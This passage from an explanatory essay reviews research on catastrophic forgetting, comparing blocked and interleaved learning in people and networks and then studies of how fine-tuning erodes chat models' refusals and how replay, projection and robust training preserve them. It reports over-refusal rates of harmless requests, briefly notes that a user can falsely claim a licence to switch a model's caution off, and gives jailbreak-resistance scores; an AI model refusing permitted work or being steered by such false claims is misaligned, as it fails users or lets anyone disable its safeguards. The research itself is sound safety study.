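More replay can also slow new learning. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) finds that a large store of old examples greatly reduces forgetting but makes a network less able to learn new tasks, because new examples contribute less to each training step. The timing of replay also matters. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) shows mathematically that when tasks are very different, learning the new one first and rehearsing the old ones afterwards can cause less forgetting than mixing them.

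None of these adjustments helps if the old and new material require different answers to the same input. Ans and Rousset faced this problem in their arithmetic experiments, where 5 + 7 is 12 in decimal notation and 14 in base 8. They added two input units to show which operation applied. This context cue let one set of weights give both answers. Without it, replay would have trained the network to answer 12 while the new lessons trained it to answer 14.

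## Learning two rules for the same object

Psychologists have tested people on problems like Ans and Rousset's two kinds of addition, where the right response to an object depends on the context. Of the laboratory work on interference, these studies come closest to the problem of competing values, because a chat model also has to judge one request by two standards. Surprisingly, they found that people sometimes learn two such rules better one at a time, although that schedule makes standard networks forget the first.

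### Trees in two gardens

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked people to plant trees in two virtual gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness, with five levels of each. Only leafiness affected growth in one garden, and only branchiness in the other. On each trial, participants saw a picture of the north or south garden, then a tree, and chose whether to plant it. They won or lost points according to how well the tree grew. Nobody told them which features mattered, so they had to work out both rules from the points.

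Each participant had 200 training trials in each garden. One group finished all the trials for one garden before starting on the other. Psychologists call this blocked training, and it corresponds to sequential training in a network. A second group changed gardens every 20 trials, a third changed every two, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. All four groups then took a test on new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

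The group trained in blocks of 200 trials beat the interleaved group by 0.47 standard deviations, even though this test resembled the interleaved group's training. It beat the group that switched gardens every two trials by 0.80. The fully blocked group was ahead of the interleaved group even on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had practised only one such change. Flesch and colleagues analysed only people who scored above 55% on the test, so the comparison leaves out anyone who learned almost nothing.

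The researchers also trained image-recognition networks on pictures of the trees and gardens, with 10,000 trials for each garden. Networks with interleaved training soon mastered both rules. Networks with blocked training fell to chance accuracy in the first garden.

### What the errors revealed

Suppose that leafiness and branchiness each range from −2 to 2, and that a tree grows well if the feature that matters in its garden is above zero. A tree with leafiness 2 and branchiness 1 belongs in both gardens, but one with leafiness 2 and branchiness −1 belongs only in the garden where leafiness matters. Someone could ignore which garden a tree is for and plant it whenever its two levels add up to more than zero, tossing a coin when they add up to zero. If we leave out trees whose relevant feature is zero, this person would be right 80% of the time. All the mistakes would be on trees that belong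 in only one garden, and the person would be right about those only half the time.

People who had interleaved training leaned towards this single rule, and the irrelevant feature influenced their choices more than it did the blocked group's. A description with two separate rules still fitted every group better than one with a single rule, but the difference was largest in the blocked group. Interleaving had partly merged the two rules.

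The groups differed mainly in how accurately they had learned the rules. They made random errors at similar rates, and a model in which people in the interleaved group learned both rules accurately but sometimes applied the wrong one failed to explain the data. The blocked group had kept the two rules apart, rather like the splitters in the study by Holton and colleagues.

The benefit of blocked training depended on the rules. In another version of the experiment, growth in each garden depended on a combination of leafiness and branchiness, a rule that is hard to put into words. Blocked and interleaved training led to equal test scores. People with blocked training still learned the boundaries between good and bad trees more accurately, but they also made more random errors, which cancelled out the advantage.

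Prior knowledge of the trees mattered too. Before training, a new group of participants arranged trees on a screen by how similar they looked. When each rule used one feature, blocked training most helped the people whose arrangements already separated leafiness from branchiness. This may be because they only had to learn which feature went with which garden, while the others also had to discover the features.

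Flesch and colleagues tried to give a network the same head start. They first trained a network to compress pictures of trees into the activity of two units and then reconstruct the pictures. It saw no gardens and received no points, but the two units came to represent leafiness and branchiness. They then froze this network and used it as the first stage of a larger network that learned the gardening task. Blocked training now caused less forgetting, but still a substantial amount. This fits McRae and Hetherington's finding that knowledge of a domain protects a network, but it doesn't explain why people do better with blocks than with interleaving.

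### Gating by context

In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) built a network that reproduces the human pattern. They replaced the trees with blurred spots whose horizontal position mattered in one task and vertical position in the other. The network had 100 hidden units, and two input units, one for each task, served as the context cue.

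In a standard network, a hidden unit is inactive whenever its total input is below zero. During interleaved training, some units acquire a positive weight from one task's cue and a negative weight from the other's, so they are gated by context, active in one task and inactive in the other. An inactive unit contributes nothing to the output, and gradient steps don't change its weights.

Blocked training produces no such gates in a standard network, which fails to learn to use the cue just as McCloskey and Cohen's network did with its list cue. When Flesch and colleagues set opposite cue weights by hand, the network learned the tasks in sequence without forgetting. They then looked for a way in which a network could learn the gates for itself, and added a second rule for changing the weights:

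1. After each trial, the network takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce its error.
2. A Hebbian step then strengthens connections between units that are active together. The version used here also keeps the weights from growing without limit.
3. Over many trials, the Hebbian step aligns a hidden unit's weights with the direction in which the inputs vary most. In this task, that direction was the difference between the two cues, so the cue weights took opposite signs.
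4. When the second task begins, units that serve the first task are silent, which protects their weights.

This solves the forgetting, but a network with perfect gates would do equally well with interleaving. To reproduce the human difficulty, Flesch and colleagues made the cue change slowly:

cue now = (1 − α) × current task + α × cue on the previous trial

If α is 0.8, for example, and the trials switch to the south garden after a long run in the north, the network's first cue is 0.8 for north and 0.2 for south. By the fourth trial in the south, the cue for south reaches 0.59. This delay hardly matters in a block of 200 trials. But when the order is random, the cue averages only 0.6 for the correct garden and 0.4 for the wrong one. The network then has little to distinguish the tasks by, and gradually moves towards a single rule that works wherever the tasks agree.

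With both changes, the networks did better after blocked training than after interleaved training, even with only 200 trials per task. Like people, the networks trained on interleaved tasks had more trouble with items that required different answers in the two tasks.

The Hebbian step worked best when the cue was the largest source of variation in the input, which is rarely true of real pictures. With the original trees, training was unstable until the researchers applied this step only to connections from the cue units, in effect identifying the cue for the network. Forgetting also increased as the blocks got longer. *Representation Learning for Continual Task Performance* (Flesch, 2022) describes a version in which the cue for the second task included a negative value for the first, which gave the network an extra signal to suppress what it had learned before.

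### Control that is slow to switch

In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022), Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues reached a similar explanation with a different task. Their network had to judge which of two people, from a set of 16, ranked higher in popularity or competence, and a cue indicated which trait to use. The ranks on the two traits were independent. The researchers had learned that human participants struggled with this task when the traits were interleaved.

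The model draws on theories of cognitive control, in which the prefrontal cortex keeps track of the current goal and adjusts activity elsewhere in the brain to suit it. For each trait, a control layer left the activity of half the hidden units unchanged and set the other half to zero, swapping the halves when the trait changed. Russin and colleagues set this arrangement by hand. It let the network retain both traits after blocked training, whereas the network without it forgot the first trait while learning the second. The network with the control layer still performed perfectly when the traits were interleaved.

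The researchers then let the control signal persist after a change of trait. In their main test, the previous trait's signal fell by only 0.1 on each trial, so units that should have been off stayed on at 0.9, then 0.8, and took ten trials to shut down completely. When traits came in random order, they changed every two trials on average, so both halves of the network were on most of the time. Performance fell under interleaving but barely changed under blocked training.

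Russin and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off: strong control prevents forgetting but makes switching harder. When they reduced the control signal to a tenth of its strength, interleaving no longer hurt performance. But their formula subtracts 0.1 from the old signal on every trial, so a signal that starts at 0.1 immediately falls to zero. The weaker signal also still prevented forgetting, so switching became easier without a trade-off.

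Both models reproduce the human disadvantage under interleaving by assuming that people are slow to let go of the previous context. That is plausible, because people are usually slower and less accurate just after changing tasks. But the researchers added the delay to reproduce this kind of result, and Russin and colleagues acknowledge that the network did not need it for their task.

### When people see the cue and still mix up the rules

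Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024), in *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, offer another explanation. Their participants read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. Each story began in one of two cafés, and the same event had different consequences in each. Nobody told participants that the café mattered. On a final test with the cafés in random order, people who had read the stories in blocks, 40 at a time from the same café, got 88% of the predictions right, compared with 59% for those who had alternated between cafés. Guessing would give 50%.

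Because the alternating group might have overlooked the café, the researchers told another group to pay attention to the setting and printed it in bold in every sentence. This group reached only 68%, so people can notice a cue, know that it matters and still have trouble connecting it to the right rule.

Beukers and colleagues suggest that people form a separate representation when their expectations fail badly. After 40 stories in one café, a reader has firm expectations, and the first stories in the other café contradict them. When the stories alternate, expectations never become firm enough for a large surprise, so the reader tends to average the two patterns. The researchers built this idea into a statistical model, which predicted that blocked training would help more if it came early, before the learner had formed a blurred representation, and a further experiment confirmed this. The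 model's first version could not match the blocked group's results, but it fitted much better once the researchers stopped it from treating one unpredictable step in the stories as evidence of a new pattern.

### When mixing helps people

Blocked practice is often worse for people than interleaved practice. Flesch and colleagues cite studies in which interleaving helped people learn badminton serves, translation and mathematical concepts. Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, note that students may find blocked practice easier, but learn more and forget less when they practise several skills together.

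This may be partly because many of these studies teach a different skill from the garden task. A student with a page of mixed mathematics problems has to recognise which method each problem needs, and blocked practice removes that decision. In the garden task, a picture shows which rule to use. The type of rule also matters. According to *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), people tend to benefit from blocks when a simple rule defines a category and from interleaving when they have to combine several features.

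Task similarity can also change the result. In the seed study by Menghi and colleagues, similarity hurt performance, but everyone alternated between the tasks, so the study could not show whether the schedule was responsible. *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, a later study by Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues, compared interleaved and blocked training. Interleaving again hurt performance on similar tasks, while blocked training improved it and helped people transfer what they had learned. But this benefit appeared only when people learned the conceptual task before the spatial one.

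Timing and labels may also matter. In *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep* (Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues, 2025), people learned three rules for classifying insects by their legs, antennae or jaws. In the first experiment, with 89 people, the colour of a planet shown before each insect indicated which rule to use. The blocked group was more accurate than the interleaved group late in training (80% against 67%), but their scores on a mixed test the same day did not differ significantly (75% and 73%).

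In the second experiment, 103 people saw the insect first and then a meaningful label, such as "Cold" or "Warm", that indicated the rule. This time the blocked group kept its advantage on the test and a day later. Habibi and colleagues changed both the order and the labels, so we can't tell which one made the difference. They had also expected a night's sleep to help the interleaved groups, as one might predict if sleep trains the cortex on mixed memories, but neither group improved overnight in either experiment.

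Flesch also tested whether the garden result extended to more abstract features. In the first experiment, 179 people judged animals and 185 judged vehicles by size in one context and speed in another. Blocked training gave no significant advantage in test accuracy for animals or vehicles. People with interleaved training leaned more towards a single rule for both contexts, as with the trees. But some participants may have memorised individual pictures or used features other than size and speed.

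The accuracy advantage of blocked training is therefore fragile, and it does not show that people generally learn competing rules best in blocks. The evidence that interleaving can blur two rules together is somewhat stronger, because the blurring appeared even in several experiments where overall scores were equal.

### From gardens to requests

These findings give developers little reason to teach a language model one value at a time, because standard networks trained by gradient steps need interleaving to learn the gates. Repeatedly alternating between blocks of each task can also work. Mayo and colleagues trained networks on two image-recognition tasks, with a separate set of output units for each, and switched tasks after every 15 passes through the images. The networks eventually learned both, but needed more than twice as much training as for either task alone.

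A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and the order of those examples can have the opposite effect. Russin and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nine examples in which an animal's colour determined one coordinate of its location and its species determined the other. Both models were better at predicting the locations of new combinations when related examples were grouped together. The same model may therefore benefit from grouped examples in its prompt and interleaved examples in its training.

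With either kind of learning, two rules can coexist only if the learner can tell when each applies. Many requests to a chat model, such as the question about killing a frozen program, contain the necessary cue, and larger reward models seem better at telling such requests apart.

The fireworks request is more like a tree shown without a garden. Without the garden pictures, no rule could have scored above 80% on the trees in the earlier example, because any rule would be wrong half the time on trees that belonged in only one garden.

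Participants could also trust the pictures, whereas a user can lie about the context. A user who wants to ignite a charge can claim to run licensed displays. If the model relies on that claim as participants relied on the garden picture, any user can choose which rule it applies. Better gating would make this worse, because a false claim would switch off the model's caution more completely.

The two cases would differ even if the cue were trustworthy. In each garden, one feature had no bearing on the right answer, so the best learner ignored it. A model can rarely ignore either the usefulness or the danger of an answer. A licensed operator's question still carries some risk, and a suspicious question may have a safe and useful answer. Blending the two features lost people points in the gardens, but a blended rule is closer to what developers want here. Yuan and colleagues use one such blend,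 a score that multiplies helpfulness by safety. The garden experiment assigned each tree an exact number of points, but there is no comparable measure of how much danger a useful answer can justify.

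## Training values one after another

Language models come closest to McCloskey and Cohen's experiments when a developer trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests and a customer then trains it on material that contains no refusals. The old account of interference should therefore fit this case better than any other.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safety of chat models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, cite later work that found the same in other models. They also cite Ung and colleagues, who tried safety training and task training in both orders and found that safety suffered more when the task came second. Retroactive interference predicts this, because later training damages what was learned earlier.

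### Three tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two open chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers tried all six orders. Before training, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the 240 harmful requests in their main test and Llama with 5.8%. Afterwards, the rates averaged 68.7% and 33.5% across the six orders, and both models ended above their starting rates in every order.

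The damage from a task depended on which tasks came before it. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose to only 10.4% when it learned the science questions first, but ended at 47.7% on average when it learned them last. Three rounds of training on code alone also raised harmful compliance, by 17.5 percentage points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama, so the tasks did not have to differ from one another to do damage.

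The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. On a test of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, Mistral's refusals fell from 13% to 4% and Llama's from 72% to 12%. Many users would welcome that change, but it makes the cause harder to identify, because forgetting caution and learning a habit of answering would each reduce refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

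### Replaying safety examples

If later training overwrites a model's refusals, mixing the old safety data into that training should protect them. Developers rarely publish that data, so Fang and colleagues used generative replay, prompting each model to write questions on safety topics and then answer them. They removed duplicates and off-topic questions, used a separate classifier to find unsafe answers, and rewrote those answers as refusals. The resulting examples made up 10% of the training data for each of five ordinary tasks.

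Averaged over the five tasks, replay reduced the share of test requests that received unsafe answers from 6.28% to 0.58% in Llama 3, from 16.41% to 10.70% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and from 45.54% to 13.68% in Mistral. Accuracy on the new tasks mostly changed little, although Mistral lost nine points on one.

For Llama 3, however, most of the improvement came from rewriting unsafe answers as refusals. When Fang and colleagues replayed the model's answers unedited, its unsafe rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no replay. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, while replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58%. Llama 3 had not produced these refusals itself, so they were largely new training material.

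OLMo2 is a better example of retention. Its developers published their training data, so Fang and colleagues could replay the original safety examples, which reduced its unsafe rate from 0.95% to 0.60%. Replaying unedited examples generated by the model itself worked equally well, at 0.55%. But the unsafe rate was already so low that the benefit was small in absolute terms.

Publicly available safety datasets were a risky substitute. Mixing in BeaverTails raised Llama 3's unsafe rate to 31.60%, five times the rate without any safety data. Aegis made Llama 3 safer but OLMo2 less safe. Fang and colleagues blame low-quality or noisy examples. Replay trains a model on whatever answers the examples contain, so it preserves the model's tendency to refuse only if the examples demonstrate refusals properly.

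More replay did not always help either. When the share of self-generated examples rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's unsafe rate on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. This is puzzling, because more weight on old material should protect it better. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples add noise, but they don't test this explanation.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which safety examples are worth including in fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from a safety dataset, sorted by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. Spreading them evenly across categories of harm reduced it further, which is consistent with the toy unit's error on an old input that no replayed example covered.

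With no safety examples, the model scored 2.37 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4. Adding 150 randomly chosen examples lowered the score to 1.48, and adding 150 refusals spread across the categories lowered it to 1.19. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 and 0.53, so careful selection mattered mainly when there were few examples. Adding more safety examples also made the model refuse harmless questions more often, such as how to kill a Python process.

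Pham and colleagues describe their method as a way to prevent forgetting. But "LLaMA 2 7B" normally refers to the version Meta released without chat or safety training, which would have had few refusals to forget. The method had a similar but smaller effect on Llama 3 Instruct, which did have safety training. With 100 examples, the model's harmfulness score was 0.70 with selected refusals and 0.83 with random ones.

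### Keeping old refusals and teaching new ones

Replay can therefore make a model safer without preserving anything. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado designed an experiment that separates the two effects. They chose 500 replay examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, and mixed all 500 into the 5,000 examples of each task. The loss had three parts:

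loss = task loss + β × error on the supplied answers + α × squared difference from the original model's outputs

The last two parts apply only to the replayed examples. The outputs in the last part are the scores a model gives to every possible next token. The original model is a copy frozen before the first task. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training. With both at 0, the model learns only the tasks. With only β at 1, it also learns the supplied refusals and answers, which is supervised replay. With only α at 1, it also learns to keep its outputs close to the original model's, which is a form of distillation. With both at 1, training combines supervised replay and distillation.

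The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over three of the six task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
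| Tasks and supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation left Mistral roughly where it started, as a method that only prevented forgetting would. Harmful compliance ended 5.4 points below its original level, and over-refusal ended 5.1 points above. Supervised replay moved the same two measures by 51.1 and 53.4 points. Mistral had originally complied with about half of the harmful requests, so nearly all of its refusals of those requests after supervised replay were new behaviour.

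Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. In principle, the model could have fit these examples without changing any of its decisions, but Mistral began refusing many requests that it used to answer, including harmless ones.

The balance of harmful and harmless examples affected how far refusal spread. The researchers repeated the combined training on Mistral in two task orders, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6. Like λ in the replay formula, the proportions determine the tradeoff between the two kinds of error.

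Measurements inside the models also suggest that supervised replay created a new way of refusing. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and many refusals depend on it. In Llama, deleting this direction removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that they measured one direction in one layer, so the new refusals may depend on a different direction or layer.

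Whether it is desirable to preserve a model's behaviour depends on the original model. Distillation left Mistral complying with nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama refusing three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. SafeLoRA, which restricts weight changes instead of replaying examples, lowered Llama's harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado count this increase as a drawback, but it also brought Llama closer to its original behaviour.

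Scores on the three new tasks were similar in all four conditions, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these differences. A smaller test on Google's Gemma, in one task order, showed the same contrast between supervised replay and distillation. The models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Other models judged every answer, and no human checked their judgments.

### When safety training comes second

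Safety training can also damage what a model learned earlier. For example, a model may follow instructions less well after it learns to refuse. Researchers call this loss of general ability or usefulness the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat part of the tax as interference and try to remove that interference from each gradient step.

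Their method starts with small samples of general material, such as 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It computes the gradient for each sample and converts the gradients into directions u₁ and u₂, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. If g is the gradient from the safety examples, the model takes its step along

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

This method subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general directions, an operation called projection. According to the formula for small steps, updating the model along the remaining gradient does not change the loss on the general samples. Sun and colleagues also prove that, of all the directions that leave this loss unchanged, the remaining gradient reduces the safety loss fastest.

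Projection works well in the toy unit with two weights. After learning task A and taking one step on task B, the unit has weights of (0.4, 0.5), and B's gradient is (0.8, 0). A's gradient lies along the line (1, 1), so projection removes the part of B's gradient along that line and leaves (0.4, −0.4). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.36, 0.54). This step raises the second weight, which training on B alone never does. The output on B falls from 0.4 to 0.36, closer to its target of 0, while the output on A stays at 0.9. Further steps bring the weights to (0, 0.9), close to the (0, 1) that interleaving produces.

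The method fails when two lessons are incompatible. If they require different outputs for the input (1, 1), both gradients lie along the same line, so projection removes the entire step and the unit learns nothing from the new lesson.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows two of the ten benchmarks, one for resisting harmful requests and one for following instructions. Higher scores are better on both.

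| Training | Llama 3.1: resisting harm | Llama 3.1: instructions | Qwen2.5: resisting harm | Qwen2.5: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 95.5 | 51.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 97.1 | 64.0 |

Projection recovered nearly all the lost instruction-following in Qwen2.5 and about 60% of it in Llama 3.1, and both models kept most or all of their safety gains on this test. The recovered part of the loss was therefore avoidable, as we would expect if safety training had overwritten abilities compatible with it. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, a form of replay, reduced safety much more than projection did. The general examples may have worked against refusal, or they may only have diluted the safety data.

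The paper's average gain is less informative. Sun and colleagues report that projection raised the average gain over the original model from 19.74% to 32.98% in Llama 3.1 and from 33.98% to 42.74% in Qwen2.5. The figure averages percentage changes across all ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. On one test of factual questions, Llama 3.1 scored 1.90% originally, 0.28% after ordinary safety training, and 3.28% with projection. The difference between the last two scores accounts for more than the whole improvement in Llama's average. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

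The method also protects only what the general samples represent. Qwen2.5 originally got 3.3% of the factual questions right. After DPO, it scored 1.9% with projection based on helpful answers alone and 3.2% with projection based on truthful answers. The directions go out of date as the weights change, so the researchers recalculated them every five steps. When they calculated the directions only once, the score fell to 1.5%, about the same as without projection.

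Sun and colleagues say that interference is only one cause of the alignment tax. They also list the choice of data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, training settings and sensitivity to the choice of benchmark. Poorly calibrated refusals can make a model less useful without any forgetting; for example, a model that has learned to refuse chemistry questions may still retain all its earlier knowledge of chemistry.

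### Learning from one's own answers

Much of the evidence so far comes from training set up to study forgetting, and developers' own pipelines may cause less of it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 publicly available models with the earlier versions their developers had trained them from. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. This count reveals forgetting that an average score would hide if the model also learned new facts.

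Teaching models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting. Scores fell most on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics scores improved considerably. Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training pipelines cause far less forgetting than earlier studies suggested. But their questions tested only knowledge and reasoning, so they could miss a model that kept its facts but stopped refusing requests it had been trained to refuse.

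The training method may also matter. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing*. Supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on five other tasks, two of them safety tests, by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 14.6 points with no average loss on the other tasks. The same contrast appeared with other tasks and with Qwen2.5.

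Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced. In their supervised training, a larger model wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning also usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but removing it had little effect in most cases. Training on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or none.

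To explain this, Chen and colleagues used a simplified model in which the probabilities of different answers form a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised learning moved some probability out of the old hump to cover the new answers. Reinforcement learning shifted the new hump into place and left the old one largely alone. When the model started with only one hump, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised learning. The explanation therefore assumes that a language model already keeps its old knowledge and the new task somewhat separate. Chen and colleagues consider this plausible but do not prove it.

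Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar view of on-policy training and extended it to learning from examples. In their method, self-distillation, one copy of the model, the teacher, has a worked example in its prompt. Another copy, the student, answers without the example and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's answer. They reported that this let a model learn several skills in sequence without catastrophic forgetting.

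### Smaller steps

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenged the idea that supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting because it relies on other people's answers. They repeated experiments from both groups and changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step).

In one of Chen and colleagues' settings, Llama 3.1 8B again learned general-knowledge questions. With the original learning rate and batches of 128, supervised fine-tuning raised its score on those questions by 9.3 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 33. With a fifth of that learning rate and batches of 16, fine-tuning raised the first score by 12.1 points and the second by 0.6. Reinforcement learning raised the first by 12 points and lowered the second by 1.2.

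This result helps distinguish forgetting from conflict. If a model can learn a new task just as well without losing the old ones, then some set of weights can handle them all, and the earlier loss came from overwriting rather than conflict. Different training settings may also be one reason research groups disagree about whether mathematics training weakens refusals.

It is less clear why smaller steps help so much here, and Joshi and colleagues do not offer an explanation. Changing the learning rate did not prevent catastrophic forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's network, but that network lacked Llama's extensive pretraining, which may explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs during training, but neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting.

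On-policy training kept an advantage in some of their tests. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer American bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning at its best compromise gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other abilities, while on-policy self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although high ones could still cause severe forgetting.

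Safety declined somewhat, even with settings chosen to limit forgetting. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores on two safety tests, where higher is better.

| Training | Handling harmful prompts | Handling jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 21.5 |
| Science questions, supervised | 75.1 | 18.0 |
| Science questions, self-distillation | 73.0 | 13.4 |
| Bar exam, supervised | 65.2 | 10.7 |
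| Bar exam, self-distillation | 70.9 | 11.8 |

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. After the science training, supervised fine-tuning did better than self-distillation on both tests, so training a model on its own answers does not reliably protect its safety. A customer who chose settings only by bar exam performance would have no reason to notice the loss of safety.

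### Preparing for later training

Replay, projection and careful settings all have to be applied by whoever trains the model last. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should instead make the original safety training harder to undo.

They trained models of several sizes first for safety and then on mathematics problems, using a wide range of settings. The further a model's output probabilities moved from their starting point, the more its safety score fell, although larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues had linked forgetting in general to this drift, but Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold.

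Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's current answers. Sabbaghi and colleagues maximise the lowest average reward among all the models within a certain distance of the current one. They show that this amounts to replacing the average reward with

−λ × log(average of e^(−reward/λ))

where a smaller λ puts more weight on the worst answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With λ at 0.1, however, it scores only 0.23 on the new measure, while the first still scores 0.8. A little further training could make the second model's bad answers more common, whereas the first has none to build on.

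Sabbaghi and colleagues report that this training substantially reduced the later loss of safety in several models, whether the later training was supervised or used reinforcement learning. It also helped preserve mathematical ability when a model later learned programming. The guarantee covers only models that stay within the chosen distance, and a customer who trains long enough or with large enough steps can move a model beyond it.

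## Whether overwritten behaviour is lost or only hidden

When further training makes a chat model answer requests it used to refuse, it may have destroyed whatever produced the refusals, or it may only have made another response stronger. Both would produce the same test score. Memory researchers have faced this problem since the 1890s. MacLeod's *Interference theory* describes an early experiment in which John Bergström had people sort 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each, then sort them again with the piles in new places. The second sort took much longer, and people often put cards where they had belonged the first time. Bergström concluded that the old associations had survived and were interfering with the second sort.

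### Unlearning and competition

The theory that *rent* and *lease* both survive and compete at recall goes back to John McGeoch in the 1930s. Melton and Irwin argued in 1940 that some unlearning must also occur, and they compared it to extinction in animals. A rat that presses a lever for food gradually stops pressing once the food stops coming. In the same way, a person who thinks of *rent* while learning the second list gets no credit for it, so the association weakens.

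Their evidence, the rarity of wrong-list answers, is not conclusive, because people may think of the wrong word, recognise it as wrong and keep quiet. Barnes and Underwood avoided this problem by showing people each syllable and asking for both adjectives. People still failed to recall about half of the first list, even though they did not have to choose between the two words. This favours unlearning, although some competition may have remained. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that recalling some items makes it harder to recall others, so giving the newer adjective first may have blocked the older one.

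An extinguished response often returns after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. If words from the first list behave like extinguished responses, they should become easier to recall over time without practice. According to *Interference and Forgetting*, two decades of research supported this prediction. People do not always recall more of the first list in absolute terms, because even older associations also recover and compete with it. Cox and colleagues' finding that retroactive interference had disappeared by the next day fits this account.

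Spontaneous recovery shows that unlearning need not destroy a memory, and extinction itself doesn't seem to destroy one. In *Context, time, and memory retrieval in the interference paradigms of Pavlovian learning*, Bouton (1993) concluded that animals keep memories of both phases of interference experiments, and that context and time influence which memory affects their behaviour. MacLeod also describes experiments from 1914 in which Heine found strong retroactive interference when people had to recall nonsense syllables, but none when they only had to recognise them. Ratcliff's networks, by contrast, forgot even when tested on recognition.

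### Relearning as a measure

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of memory in the 1880s, found a way to detect memories that people could not recall. He relearned old lists and measured how much work he saved:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

If someone needed 20 repetitions to learn a list and 8 to relearn it, the savings are 60%. Hetherington and Seidenberg found savings in the addition network, but later studies found networks with none.

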